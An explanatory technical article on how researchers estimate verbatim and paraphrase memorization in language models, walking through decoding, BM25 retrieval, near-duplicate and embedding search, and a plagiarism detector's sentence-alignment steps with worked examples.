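# Measuring verbatim and paraphrase memorization in language models with text retrieval and plagiarism detectors

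## What memorization means here and how the estimate is made

In research on language models, memorization means that a model has encoded particular passages of its training text strongly enough to generate them again, exactly or in altered form. A language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the program predicts a huge body of existing writing well. The weights mostly hold general information, such as grammar, common facts and habits of style, but they also hold some specific text, such as a particular email signature or a chapter of a particular novel. It is hard to establish how much of the training text a model has memorized because nobody knows how to look a passage up in the weights, so researchers study the model's output instead.

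One method gives the model the opening of a training text and searches the training data for passages that resemble what the model generates next. A plagiarism detector, a program that looks for copied and reworded passages, then compares the generated text with each passage found. The result is a percentage whose meaning depends on how the model generates text, what counts as a match, and which texts the search covers.

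### How a model generates text

A model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model's weights determine the probability of each possible next token. A separate rule, the decoding method, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after "The ferry left the" a model gives "harbor" a probability of 50%, "dock" 30%, "island" 15% and "chair" 5%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "harbor", so a prompt yields the same continuation every time, apart from small effects of hardware and numerical precision. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so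 it would produce "dock" in about three runs out of ten.

Users can adjust the draw. Temperature divides the model's raw scores by a number t before converting them into probabilities. With t = 2 the distribution flattens, and "harbor" falls to 38% while "chair" rises to 12%; as t approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales them, so k = 2 leaves "harbor" and "dock". Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so p = 0.9 leaves three. (The last two are easy to confuse: Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis on memorization, gives "nucleus sampling" as another name for keeping a fixed number of tokens.)

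The decoding method changes how much training text a model reproduces. If a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, plain sampling reproduces the whole passage about 60% of the time, compared with about 0.5% at 90% per token. Greedy decoding reproduces it every time in both cases, because the correct token always ranks first. If the correct token ranks second at even one position, though, the greedy output diverges from the passage.

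Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe an extreme case from their earlier work. Starting from a short snippet of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model produced fluent prose that resembled Kadrey's text but did not reproduce it. A model can therefore memorize one book and not another, so a single percentage averages over text memorized to very different degrees.

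Reproduction matters for privacy because training data contain personal details. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that models repeated email addresses exactly more often than other kinds of personal information, and phone numbers much less often. Reproduction also matters for copyright. Lemley and Cooper count more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI, and courts have split on whether a model itself contains a copy of a work. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while the English High Court reached the opposite conclusion for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Both concerns extend to paraphrase, because infringement does not require identical wording and a patient's history is just as exposed when the model rephrases it.

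### Three definitions

Each definition below splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix. The experimenter prompts the model with the prefix and withholds the suffix. The text the model generates is called the continuation.

The strictest definition comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some k-token prefix p followed directly by s, and the model, prompted with p, produces exactly s under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. In their experiments, s was 50 tokens long, on average 127 characters or 25 words. The test takes little compute and a positive result is hard to dispute,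 but a single changed comma makes it fail. Researchers still use it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies it with 32 tokens of prefix and 32 of suffix, but questions whether such a strict requirement makes for a robust definition.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, relaxed the test to allow for such changes. They compared the continuation with the true suffix using BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and counted the suffix as memorized when the score exceeded 0.75. This counted up to twice as many suffixes as exact matching. They chose the threshold by looking at examples and warn that it may both overcount and undercount, since a human reader would not necessarily see copying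 in every case above it. Because BLEU measures shared wording, a thorough paraphrase scores low even if it keeps all the content. Ippolito and colleagues suggested looking to plagiarism detection for a better measure.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) took that approach in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They studied models after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller and more specialized data set. They define memorization as occurring when the continuation f(pᵢ) contains information from any suffix sⱼ in a set S. They write this as D(f(pᵢ), sⱼ) = True, where D is a function that determines whether two texts are similar. Savine, who adopts this definition, lists several options for D, including shared keywords, the longest common substring, BLEU above a threshold, and the verdict of another language model. A single shared drug name would count as memorization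 under a keyword test, but almost nothing except copying would pass a test that requires a long common substring. A reported memorization rate of, for example, 8% is therefore incomplete without a specification of D.

Zeng and colleagues used a plagiarism detector for D. The detector sorts matches into verbatim (exact copies above a minimum length), paraphrase (sentence-by-sentence rewordings) and idea (passages that condense a longer source or expand a shorter one).

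### From prompts to a percentage

The estimate runs over n prefixes. For each prefix pᵢ, a search engine returns a set Cᵢ of K candidates, the indexed suffixes that look most like the continuation. The flagged rate is then

flagged rate = (1/n) × (number of prefixes pᵢ for which D(f(pᵢ), s) = True for at least one s in Cᵢ)

Zeng and colleagues describe dividing the number of "memorized cases" by n. In the formula, a case is one flagged continuation, however many candidates it matches. They set n to 10,000 and K to 10. With that many prefixes, the standard error is only about 0.4 percentage points at a flagged rate of 20%, so the serious uncertainty is in what D flags rather than in random sampling.

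An invented example shows the steps. Imagine a model that has trained on 10,000 reports from a local newspaper, one of which begins:

> The ferry Marguerite left Port Ellery at six on Tuesday morning with forty passengers and a cargo of seed potatoes.

and continues:

The ferry's engine failed two miles out. The captain, Ruth Adeyemi, anchored off Gull Rock and radioed for help. A tug from the mainland arrived at noon.

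Prompting comes first. The experimenter gives the model the opening sentence and nothing else, with no instruction to summarize or to recite. (Zeng and colleagues cut their texts after 50 tokens wherever that fell, or after 15 where the texts were short.) Suppose the model generates this:

> The engine stopped when the boat was two miles from shore. Ruth Adeyemi, the captain, dropped anchor near Gull Rock and radioed for help. A tug arrived from the mainland at midday.

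The next step is to search an index of the 10,000 suffixes, using each continuation as a query. The engine ranks suffixes by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so "Adeyemi" and "Gull Rock" should bring the ferry report to the top. The other nine results are the next closest matches, perhaps stories about a stranded trawler or the tug company. Comparing every continuation with every suffix would take 100 million comparisons, and keeping only ten candidates for each continuation reduces that to 100,000.

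The detector then compares the continuation with each of the ten. On the ferry report it should find a paraphrase match, and the count rises by one. The three definitions come apart as soon as the continuation changes:

| What the model generates | Exact extractability | BLEU above 0.75 | Detector, if it works as intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true suffix | yes | yes | verbatim match |
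| The true suffix, with "noon" changed to "midday" | no | yes | verbatim match |
| The rewording above | no | no | paraphrase match |
| "Engine trouble held the ferry off Gull Rock until a tug came at noon." | no | no | idea match |
| The exact closing paragraph of a different report | no | no | verbatim match |

The rewording shares no four-word sequence with the true suffix, so BLEU does not detect it. But it contains the captain's name, the place, the breakdown and the rescue, none of which the prompt revealed.

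Because of that last condition, Zeng and colleagues compare the continuation only with suffixes, leaving out the prefix. Otherwise, output that merely repeated or summarized the prompt would resemble the full training text without showing any memorization. Copying from the prompt can still affect the result, however. If the opening sentence had named Captain Adeyemi, the model could have copied her name from there, and it would still count toward the resemblance with the suffix.

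Lee, Le and colleagues (2023) built the search and detection steps in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, before the prompting step was added, to check text that GPT-2 had generated without a prefix from the training data. Such text has no "true suffix" to compare with, so searching the training data is the only way to find a source. Zeng and colleagues searched the whole set even though they had a true suffix for every prompt.

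### Own suffix and any suffix

The wider search in the last row of the table finds memorized text that a comparison with the prompt's own suffix misses. Training sets contain a lot of repeated material, such as license texts, newsletter notices and quotations, and one opening may lead to several different endings. Greedy decoding can produce only one of them. If that ending comes from another copy, the comparison counts it as a failure even though the model has reproduced training text exactly. Carlini and colleagues measured the difference on sequences that occurred about 100 times in the training data. The continuation matched the expected suffix in 15.8% of cases, while the prefix and continuation together occurred somewhere in the data in 32.6%.

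Their wider test still required an exact copy, including the prompt. The detector-based definition drops both requirements, so chance resemblances are much more likely to count as memorization. Suppose the model continues the ferry story with "Nobody was hurt, and the company apologized for the delay." Any program that can write newspaper prose might generate that sentence. If a report about a broken-down train happens to end with the same words, the two texts share 57 characters, enough to pass the 50-character minimum that Zeng and colleagues set, whereas a comparison with the ferry report alone would have found no match.

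The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of candidates. If an unrelated candidate triggers the detector with probability q, then K independent candidates produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. For q = 0.5% and K = 10 this is 4.9%, nearly ten times the risk from a single comparison. Real candidates are not independent, and because the search engine returns the ten most similar to the continuation, q is higher for them than for randomly drawn suffixes. In a larger index, the closest unrelated text is even more similar to the continuation.

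The estimate can also undercount memorization. "Any suffix" means any suffix in the index, which in Zeng and colleagues' notation holds the suffixes of the n sampled texts. A continuation copied from elsewhere in the training data, or from the texts used to train the base model before fine-tuning, isn't counted because its source isn't in the index.

### What the rate can be mistaken for

The detector measures how closely two texts resemble each other, regardless of how either was produced. The apology for the delay resembles the train report whether or not the model was trained on that report. A subtler measure of meaning has the same problem. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) scores how close outputs are in meaning to training text, but cautions that a high score cannot distinguish a leak caused by exposure to the text from legitimate similarity.

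A model reproduces a source when its continuation resembles the suffix because the model trained on that suffix or a copy of it. The names in the ferry example make this very plausible, since general knowledge of newspapers would not supply "Ruth Adeyemi" and "Gull Rock" together. With stock sentences, a close match does not show that the model trained on the source. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore insist that a generation rate is not a memorization rate and ask for a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have seen.

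Information stored in the model is a property of the weights, and it persists whether or not any prompt brings it out. Cooper and colleagues describe memorization loosely as an unusually high probability for a specific training sequence. An experiment with one prompt and one decoding method samples that property narrowly: Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test sequences from one model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450, though the weights were the same throughout. The failed attempt on *Sandman Slim* makes a similar point. The generated text named the book's hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned, so the weights held something about the novel even though the novel itself did not come out. (They may have learned the name from reviews, which is one more reason why tracing information to a source is difficult.)

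Text obtainable in practice is a narrower category, and it matters most to someone worried about a leak. A passage that appears with probability p on each attempt appears at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Cooper and colleagues found passages with probabilities as low as 10⁻²¹ that were still too high to explain by general predictability. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with that probability once, which at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for sequences that pass a test for memorization and that a fixed procedure will almost certainly generate within a realistic number of queries. The flagged rate also differs from what an outsider could extract because the experimenter has the training text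 and can prompt the model with its exact opening, which an outsider often cannot do. Lemley and Cooper point out that commercial products may also filter their output, so users may never see a passage the model has memorized.

How far, then, does the flagged rate track memorization? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Let m be the share of continuations that truly reproduce a source, r the recall (the share of those that the search and the detector together catch), and φ the false-positive rate (the share of the remaining continuations that they flag all the same). Then

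flagged rate = r × m + φ × (1 − m)

A flagged rate of 7% could arise if 10% of continuations reproduced a source and the method caught seven in ten of them with no false alarms. It could also arise if 20% did and the method caught about one in three, or if none did and φ was 7%. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring r and φ. Even a perfect value for m would cover only reproductions under one set of prompts and would not show how much more the weights contain.

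## Retrieving the likely source texts

The detector compares a continuation only with the texts that the search returns, so the method's recall depends first on the search. Comparing every continuation with every training text would remove that dependence, but it would take far too long. Lee and colleagues checked batches of 10,000 generated documents against about 8 million web pages, which makes 80 billion pairs per batch. At a thousand comparisons a second, a generous speed for a program that aligns sentences, one batch would take two and a half years. Newer training sets are much larger. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 3.2 billion documents in the training data of Olmo 2, a model whose developers publish its training text. At the same speed, checking a single response against them would take 37 days.

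Search engines avoid most of this work with an inverted index, which lists the texts that contain each word, much like the index at the back of a book. To search for "Adeyemi anchored off Gull Rock", the engine reads five lists, one for each word, and checks only the texts on them. Lee et al. and Zeng et al. both used Elasticsearch, a search engine of this type, and passed the ten highest-ranked texts to the detector.

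### How BM25 ranks texts

Elasticsearch ranks texts by a formula called BM25. Here the query q is the continuation and d is an indexed text. The score adds up one term for each word w in the query:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The first factor, IDF (inverse document frequency), gives rare words more weight. N is the number of texts in the index and n is the number that contain w. In an index of 10,000 texts, a word found in 50 of them has a weight of 5.29, and a word found in 9,900 has a weight of 0.01.

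The rest of the term depends on f, the number of times w occurs in d. In a text of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, two multiply it by 1.375, and no amount of repetition multiplies it by more than 2.2. The constant k₁, 1.2 by default, controls how quickly repetition stops paying off. Long texts match more queries by accident, so the formula also discounts them: |d| is the length of d, L is the average length in the index, and b, 0.75 by default, sets the strength of the discount. (Some implementations of BM25 leave out the constant factor k₁ + 1, which does not change the order of the results.)

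Suppose that one of 10,000 indexed suffixes reads "Council inspectors found cracks and closed the bridge." A model that trained on it might generate a near-copy, "Council inspectors found cracks, then closed the bridge," or a paraphrase, "Local engineers spotted fractures, then shut the crossing." If all the suffixes have average length, each shared word simply adds its IDF:

| Continuation | Indexed suffix | Shared words and their weights | Score |
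| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-copy | The true source | cracks 5.29, inspectors 4.60, bridge 3.50, closed 2.53, council 1.90, found 1.61, the 0.01 | 19.44 |
| Paraphrase | The true source | the 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase | "A local bakery shut after the flood." | shut 3.22, local 2.12, the 0.01 | 5.35 |

A weight of 3.22 means 400 of the suffixes contain "shut", and all of them outrank the true source. With a cutoff of ten, the search finds the source of the near-copy but misses that of the paraphrase.

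This is close to a worst case, because real continuations are dozens of words long and most rewordings keep some of the source's distinctive words. The rewording of the ferry report keeps "Adeyemi", "Gull" and "Rock", so BM25 should still rank its source first. The search is weakest on paraphrases made up of ordinary words, such as a patient's symptoms described in other terms.

### What goes into the index

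Lee and colleagues indexed whole documents from a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, so their search can find a source anywhere in the collection, whichever part of a document the model copied. But a copied passage scores lower when the document around it is long. For example, if the bridge sentence sits in an article five times the average length, and its words occur nowhere else in the article, the length discount cuts the near-copy's score from 19.44 to 7.37. The query is also a whole generated document, so documents that match the rest of it can push the source of one copied paragraph out of the ten results.

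Zeng and colleagues indexed only the suffixes of their 10,000 sampled texts. Dilution affects this index less because its entries are shorter, but it covers only a small part of the training data. The sample covers 9% of the roughly 112,000 training examples in their medical data set and 22% of the 45,000 in their news summarization set.

Their definition leaves two further gaps. The index omits the first 50 tokens of each text, so a continuation that copies the opening of another text can't be matched to its source. It also omits the target outputs, because Zeng and colleagues split only the inputs into prefix and suffix. Fine-tuning pairs each input with a desired output, which in the medical set means a patient's question with a doctor's answer. The method would miss a model that recites a doctor's answer from training, even though fine-tuning trains the model to generate those answers.

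The two percentages therefore measure different things. Lee and colleagues report the share of generated documents that resemble some text in a large web collection, while Zeng and colleagues report the share of continuations that resemble one of 10,000 withheld passages.

### Candidates and missed sources

Lee and colleagues checked whether 10 candidates were too few by rerunning the search with 5 and with 30 on text from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. In the plain temperature setting, the pipeline flagged 1.46% of documents with 5 candidates and 1.54% with 30, a difference of eight documents in 10,000. They concluded that the number of candidates has little effect on their findings, which seems right for this model and this detector.

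The check does not measure recall, though, because every setting uses the same word-based ranking. The source of the bridge paraphrase ranks below at least 400 other suffixes, so it is missing from the top 5, 10 and 30. The flat result is equally consistent with a search that puts 95% of true sources in the top five and one that puts 30% there and the rest at rank 5,000. The detector also relies on shared words, so the rate might stay flat even if a deeper search found more paraphrased sources.

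Retrieval depth can matter a great deal with a different search method and judge. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training texts equivalent to problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. They searched by meaning and had a language model judge the results. The top result was equivalent for 28.4% of the problems, but 75.9% had at least one equivalent in the top 100. Some of that rise may be false alarms. In a hand-checked sample, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not equivalent, and judging 100 candidates per problem creates many chances for such errors, although a stronger model rechecked every pair the first one accepted.

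Measuring retrieval recall directly would require rewordings whose sources are known. An experimenter could add the sources of a few hundred such rewordings to the index, search with each rewording, and count how often its source appears in the top ten results. Tests of the detector on labelled pairs do not measure retrieval, because they supply both texts.

Losses in the search and in the detector multiply. Let c be the share of true sources that are in the index at all, R the retrieval recall (the share of those that the search returns), and D the share of the returned sources that the detector recognizes. Then

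overall recall = c × R × D

and since c cannot exceed 1, overall recall is at most R × D. Take 1,000 continuations that truly reword a training text. Suppose all the sources are in the index and the search returns 600 of them. If the detector recognizes 72% of those, about what Lee and colleagues measured for paraphrases on one labelled set, the method catches 432 cases, or 43%. A flagged rate of 5% with no false alarms would then correspond to a true rate of nearly 12%. If a fifth of the sources were also missing from the index, overall recall would fall to 35%.

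The product is exact only if D comes from pairs that the search has returned. Those pairs share more words than most, which probably makes them easier for a word-based detector, so multiplying two separately measured figures may give too low a result. But no improvement to the detector could lift recall above 60% in this example. (The method may still flag a continuation whose source it missed, if another candidate happens to match.)

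### Exact and near-duplicate search

Other indexes search for matching passages directly instead of relying on whole-text word counts as BM25 does. The fastest find only exact matches. A suffix array lists every position in a corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. ("Suffix" here means everything from that position to the end of the corpus, not the withheld part of a training text.) This sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a search that halves the remaining list at each step can find them in about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens.

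Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace on such an index. For each position in a response, it finds the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. It keeps the runs that are least probable given how common their tokens are, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and displays at most ten documents containing each run. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

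The main drawback is storage. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier suffix arrays take up about six times the size of the text and Elasticsearch about twice. The paper's own index, an FM-index, is a compressed relative of the suffix array. It takes up 0.44 times the size of the text, but it is slower and has to reconstruct parts of the text during a search.

A single changed word splits an exact match in two, so paraphrasing leaves only short matches that many documents share. Renaming variables does the same to code, as *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows. OLMoTrace, which searches for exact matches, did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, which the renaming had broken up, it scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a measure of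 how near the top the true source ranks.

Peng, Wang and Deng (2023), in *Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation*, allow for a few changed tokens. They use Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens two passages share divided by the number of distinct tokens in both combined. To estimate it quickly, they assign every token a random number and call the lowest number in a passage its min-hash. Two passages have the same min-hash with probability equal to their Jaccard similarity. With 32 independent random assignments and a threshold of 0.8, a pair counts as near-duplicate if at least 26 of the 32 min-hashes match.

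A near-duplicate can start and end anywhere, and even a text of 17 tokens contains 91 passages of five or more. The algorithm therefore stores groups of passages:

1. Find the token with the lowest number in the text. Every passage that includes this token has the same min-hash, so one record covers them all.
2. Split the text at that token and repeat the first step on each piece.
3. Drop any piece shorter than a minimum length t.

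In the paper's 17-token example, with t = 5, the lowest number is at token 13. The four tokens after it are too few to keep, and the twelve before it are split at token 6. Five records cover all 91 passages. On average, a text of n distinct tokens needs 2(n + 1)/(t + 1) − 1 records. An inverted index lists the records by min-hash, and a search looks for places where enough of them overlap. For the Pile, an 825 GB training set, the index took about 100 GB per random assignment at t = 100, so 32 assignments would need more than 3 TB.

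Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 texts from each of several models without a prompt and cut them into passages of 32 tokens. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, 2.3% of the passages had a match in the Pile at a similarity of 1.0, 3.3% at 0.9 and 4.8% at 0.8, so allowing for small changes doubled the count. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, 7.2% had a match at 0.8. However, the examples they print are a software license and the heading of a court opinion with a different defendant's name. Such boilerplate is weak evidence that a model memorized one particular document.

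This search finds nearly every text that meets its similarity threshold, which BM25 can't guarantee. But the threshold rules out most paraphrases. The ferry rewording and its source share 19 of 34 distinct words, a similarity of 0.56, which is below the lowest threshold Peng and colleagues tried (0.7). BM25 would find this source easily because it gives the captain's name far more weight than "the".

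### Searching by meaning

Embedding search can match texts that share no words. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's, so a query with the word "fractures" could retrieve a text containing "cracks".

Embedding a training corpus takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors to embed 260 GB of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. At that rate, embedding Olmo 2's 22 TB of training data would take more than five months on the same machines. Texts with similar embeddings may also differ in meaning. Among the nearest 0.1% of texts, the share of true equivalents ranged from almost none at the lowest similarities to 60–85% at similarities above 0.8.

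They also ran the confirmed equivalents through standard decontamination filters, which developers use to remove test questions from training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. A filter based on 13 matching words in a row removed 6.09% of the equivalents for Codeforces and 0.10% of those for a set of short Python exercises. BM25 doesn't require consecutive matching words, so it would presumably do better, but these low removal rates show how little wording an equivalent text may share with the original.

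Embedding-based retrieval can also miss relevant texts. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue that one list of numbers per text cannot represent every combination of texts that a query might call for. They built a deliberately simple test around this limit, and leading embedding models failed it.

Soft matching keeps word order but accepts similar words. *SoftMatcha* (2025) did this with an inverted index, which could not handle more than 50 billion tokens in later tests. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) used a suffix array instead and covered 1.4 trillion tokens. It lists words similar to the first word of the query, discards those that do not occur in the corpus, extends the rest with words similar to the next query word, and repeats. It therefore avoids building most of the combinations that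 do not occur in the corpus. It also allows inserted and deleted words.

In a search for test questions in training data, exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. Soft matching added 36, of which 29 were confirmed on inspection. These included arithmetic problems with different numbers, which illustrates a risk for memorization research, since soft matching can pair texts whose content differs. For "olympics gold medalist", it ranks "olympics silver medalist" above "olympic gold medallist". It also works word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". On a paraphrase detection test, soft matching scored 84.3, BM25 82.8, and exact search 65.5, so BM25 is a competitive baseline.

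*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) uses a language model to suggest synonyms and related terms, looks up combinations of them in a suffix array, and reranks the results by meaning. On a standard retrieval benchmark, the original key terms could reach 69.6% of the relevant documents, and the added terms raised this to 85.0%. But searching for all those terms returned 3.8 million documents per query, although only 228 on average were relevant. After narrowing the results to 1,000, InfiniSearch kept 39% of the relevant documents, compared with 35% for BM25.

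InfiniSearch was then tested on the training data of Olmo 2, using the model's answer to a question about vicarious trauma, the distress of people who help trauma victims. OLMoTrace had matched a list of symptoms to texts about perfectionism and caffeine, whereas InfiniSearch found texts about vicarious trauma that generally supported the model's claims. This is a clear improvement for fact-checking, but less clearly one for measuring memorization, because many pages describe the same symptoms and the model may not have learned them from the one ranked first.

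| Tool | Text covered | Storage | Reported search time | What it finds | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens | 40 TB of disks | 4.5 seconds per response | Exact runs of tokens | Liu and colleagues |
| Infini-gram mini | 46 TB | 20 TB index | 0.4 to 25 seconds to count a string | Exact strings | Xu and colleagues |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 1.4 trillion tokens | 21.6 TB index | Under 0.3 seconds for 95% of short phrases | Phrases with similar, added or missing words | Yoneda and colleagues |
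| InfiniSearch | 4.6 trillion tokens | 22.4 TB index | 33 seconds for the first stage, on a collection of 33 billion tokens | Documents on the same subject | Ruckdeschel and colleagues |

No retrieval benchmark exists for a corpus of trillions of tokens, so Ruckdeschel and colleagues could offer only a case study at that scale. The share of true sources that such a search misses remains unknown.

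## How the plagiarism detector compares two texts

Lee et al. and Zeng et al. adapted a detector from PAN, a series of contests in detecting plagiarism and identifying authors. In the 2014 contest's text-alignment task, each program received a "suspicious" document and a possible source, and had to mark every passage of reused text. *Adaptive Algorithm for Plagiarism Detection* (Sanchez-Perez, Gelbukh and Sidorov, 2015) describes the winning entry. Memorization research uses the continuation as the suspicious document and each candidate in turn as the source.

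The program looks for pairs of similar sentences and groups neighboring pairs into passages. It then discards passages that are too dissimilar, too short or in conflict with a better match.

### Scoring pairs of sentences

In preprocessing, the detector splits both texts into sentences and words, drops tokens that do not start with a letter or digit, and lowercases everything. It also reduces each word to its stem, so "anchored" and "anchor" become the same word, and joins any sentence of one or two words to the next. It does this with standard components, the Punkt sentence splitter, the Treebank tokenizer and the Porter stemmer (contest slides by Sanchez-Perez, Sidorov and Gelbukh, 2014).

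Each sentence then becomes a vector, a list with one number for each word. The number for word t in sentence s is

w(t, s) = f(t, s) × log(|D| / n(t))

where f(t, s) is the number of times t occurs in s, |D| is the number of sentences in the two texts together, and n(t) is the number of those sentences that contain t. The second factor is called inverse sentence frequency. It resembles the IDF in BM25, except that it counts sentences in the two texts instead of texts in the whole index. A word that occurs in every sentence gets a weight of log 1 = 0, so the program can play down words like "the" without a list of words to delete.

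The program compares every sentence of the continuation with every sentence of the source, using two measures. The first is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ a(t) × b(t) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The second measure, the Dice coefficient, ignores the size of the weights, except that it leaves out words with a weight of zero. It is twice the number of distinct words the two sentences share, divided by the sum of their distinct word counts. If both measures exceed 0.33, the pair of sentences becomes a seed.

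In the ferry report example, the suffix and the rewording have three sentences each, so |D| is 6. Using natural logarithms, a word that occurs in only one of the six sentences, like "ferry", has a weight of ln 6 = 1.79. The weight is ln 3 = 1.10 for "engine", which occurs in two sentences, ln 2 = 0.69 for "from", which occurs in three, and zero for "the", which occurs in all six.

| Source sentence | Continuation sentence | Cosine | Dice | Seed |
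| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ferry's engine failed two miles out. | The engine stopped when the boat was two miles from shore. | 0.22 | 0.40 | no |
| The captain, Ruth Adeyemi, anchored off Gull Rock and radioed for help. | Ruth Adeyemi, the captain, dropped anchor near Gull Rock and radioed for help. | 0.72 | 0.87 | yes |
| A tug from the mainland arrived at noon. | A tug arrived from the mainland at midday. | 0.67 | 0.86 | yes |

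The first pair shares "engine", "two" and "mile". Each word adds 1.10² = 1.21 to the numerator, for a total of 3.62. The two vectors have lengths of 3.64 and 4.49, so the cosine is 3.62 / (3.64 × 4.49) = 0.22. Eight words, including "ferry", "failed", "stopped" and "boat", each occur in only one sentence and carry the highest weight, which lowers the score. The program therefore misses a pair that a human reader would recognize as a rewording. The six other combinations of sentences all score 0.03 or less.

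The weights come from the two texts alone, so "and" counts as much here as "Adeyemi" because each occurs in two of the six sentences. In a long document, "and" would occur in many sentences and lose most of its weight. In short texts, function words can make unrelated sentences look alike. Suppose the continuation were instead a three-sentence story about a railway that included "A train from the north arrived at six." That sentence shares "a", "from", "arrived" and "at" with the sentence about the tug. If those words occur nowhere else in the two texts and "the" occurs in all six sentences, the cosine is 0.334, just enough for a seed.

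Neither measure accounts for word order, so "The tug towed the ferry" and "The ferry towed the tug" have identical vectors. Both also treat synonyms as unrelated words. Later work puts more weight on meaning. PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection* uses the same alignment task with passages paraphrased by language models, and *PlagBench* (2025) found that GPT-4 outperformed commercial plagiarism checkers by 20%.

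### From seeds to passages

The program groups seeds that lie close together, using a parameter called maxgap, the largest number of sentences allowed between neighboring seeds:

1. Sort the seeds by their position in the continuation, and start a new group wherever the gap exceeds maxgap.
2. Divide each group again in the same way by position in the source.
3. Keep alternating between the two texts until no group splits any further.

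For example, suppose sentences 1, 2 and 3 of a continuation form seeds with sentences 1, 2 and 20 of a source, respectively. The three sentences are adjacent in the continuation, but 17 sentences separate the last seed from the other two in the source. The detector therefore splits off the last seed if maxgap is 4 and keeps it with the others if maxgap is 24.

The detector keeps reordered passages together because it measures the gaps between seeds in one text at a time. If a model moves the last sentence of a ten-sentence passage to the front, that sentence's seed is far from those of its old neighbors on a plot of one text against the other. A method based on straight-line distance would therefore separate it from the rest of the passage. But within each text, the ten sentences are still consecutive.

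A passage extends from the first sentence of its group to the last, including any unmatched sentences in between. This can recover a sentence that the model reworded too heavily to form a seed, but it can also bring in unrelated text. The program therefore adds up the sentence vectors on each side and takes the cosine of the two sums. If the cosine is below 0.4, it regroups those seeds with maxgap reduced by one, and repeats this until the passage passes or maxgap reaches 2. It discards any group that still fails at 2.

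A single seed can form a group. The sums are then just the two sentence vectors, so an isolated pair of sentences needs a cosine of at least 0.4 to be kept, even though 0.33 was enough to make it a seed. The train sentence is dropped at this point unless grouping it with a neighboring seed raises the cosine enough.

In the ferry example, the two seeds form one group with a cosine of 0.70. The passage excludes the first sentence because it is at the edge. If it had been between the other two, the passage would have included it automatically.

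### Overlaps, short passages and summaries

A sentence of the continuation can end up in two passages that match different parts of the source. Sanchez-Perez and colleagues assume that each suspicious sentence has only one origin, so the program has to choose. It scores each competing case as

q = sim(O) + (1 − sim(O)) × sim(N)

where O is the overlapping part of the continuation and N is the rest of that case's continuation passage. To compute sim, the program takes each sentence's highest cosine with any sentence of the matching source passage and averages the results. A case with 0.8 on the overlap and 0.3 on the rest scores 0.86. A rival with 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.96 and wins. The program then discards the loser entirely, including the part that was not in dispute.

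Next it removes every case in which either side has fewer than 150 characters. Because this filter runs second, a short but very close match can eliminate a longer, looser one and then be removed for its length, so neither remains.

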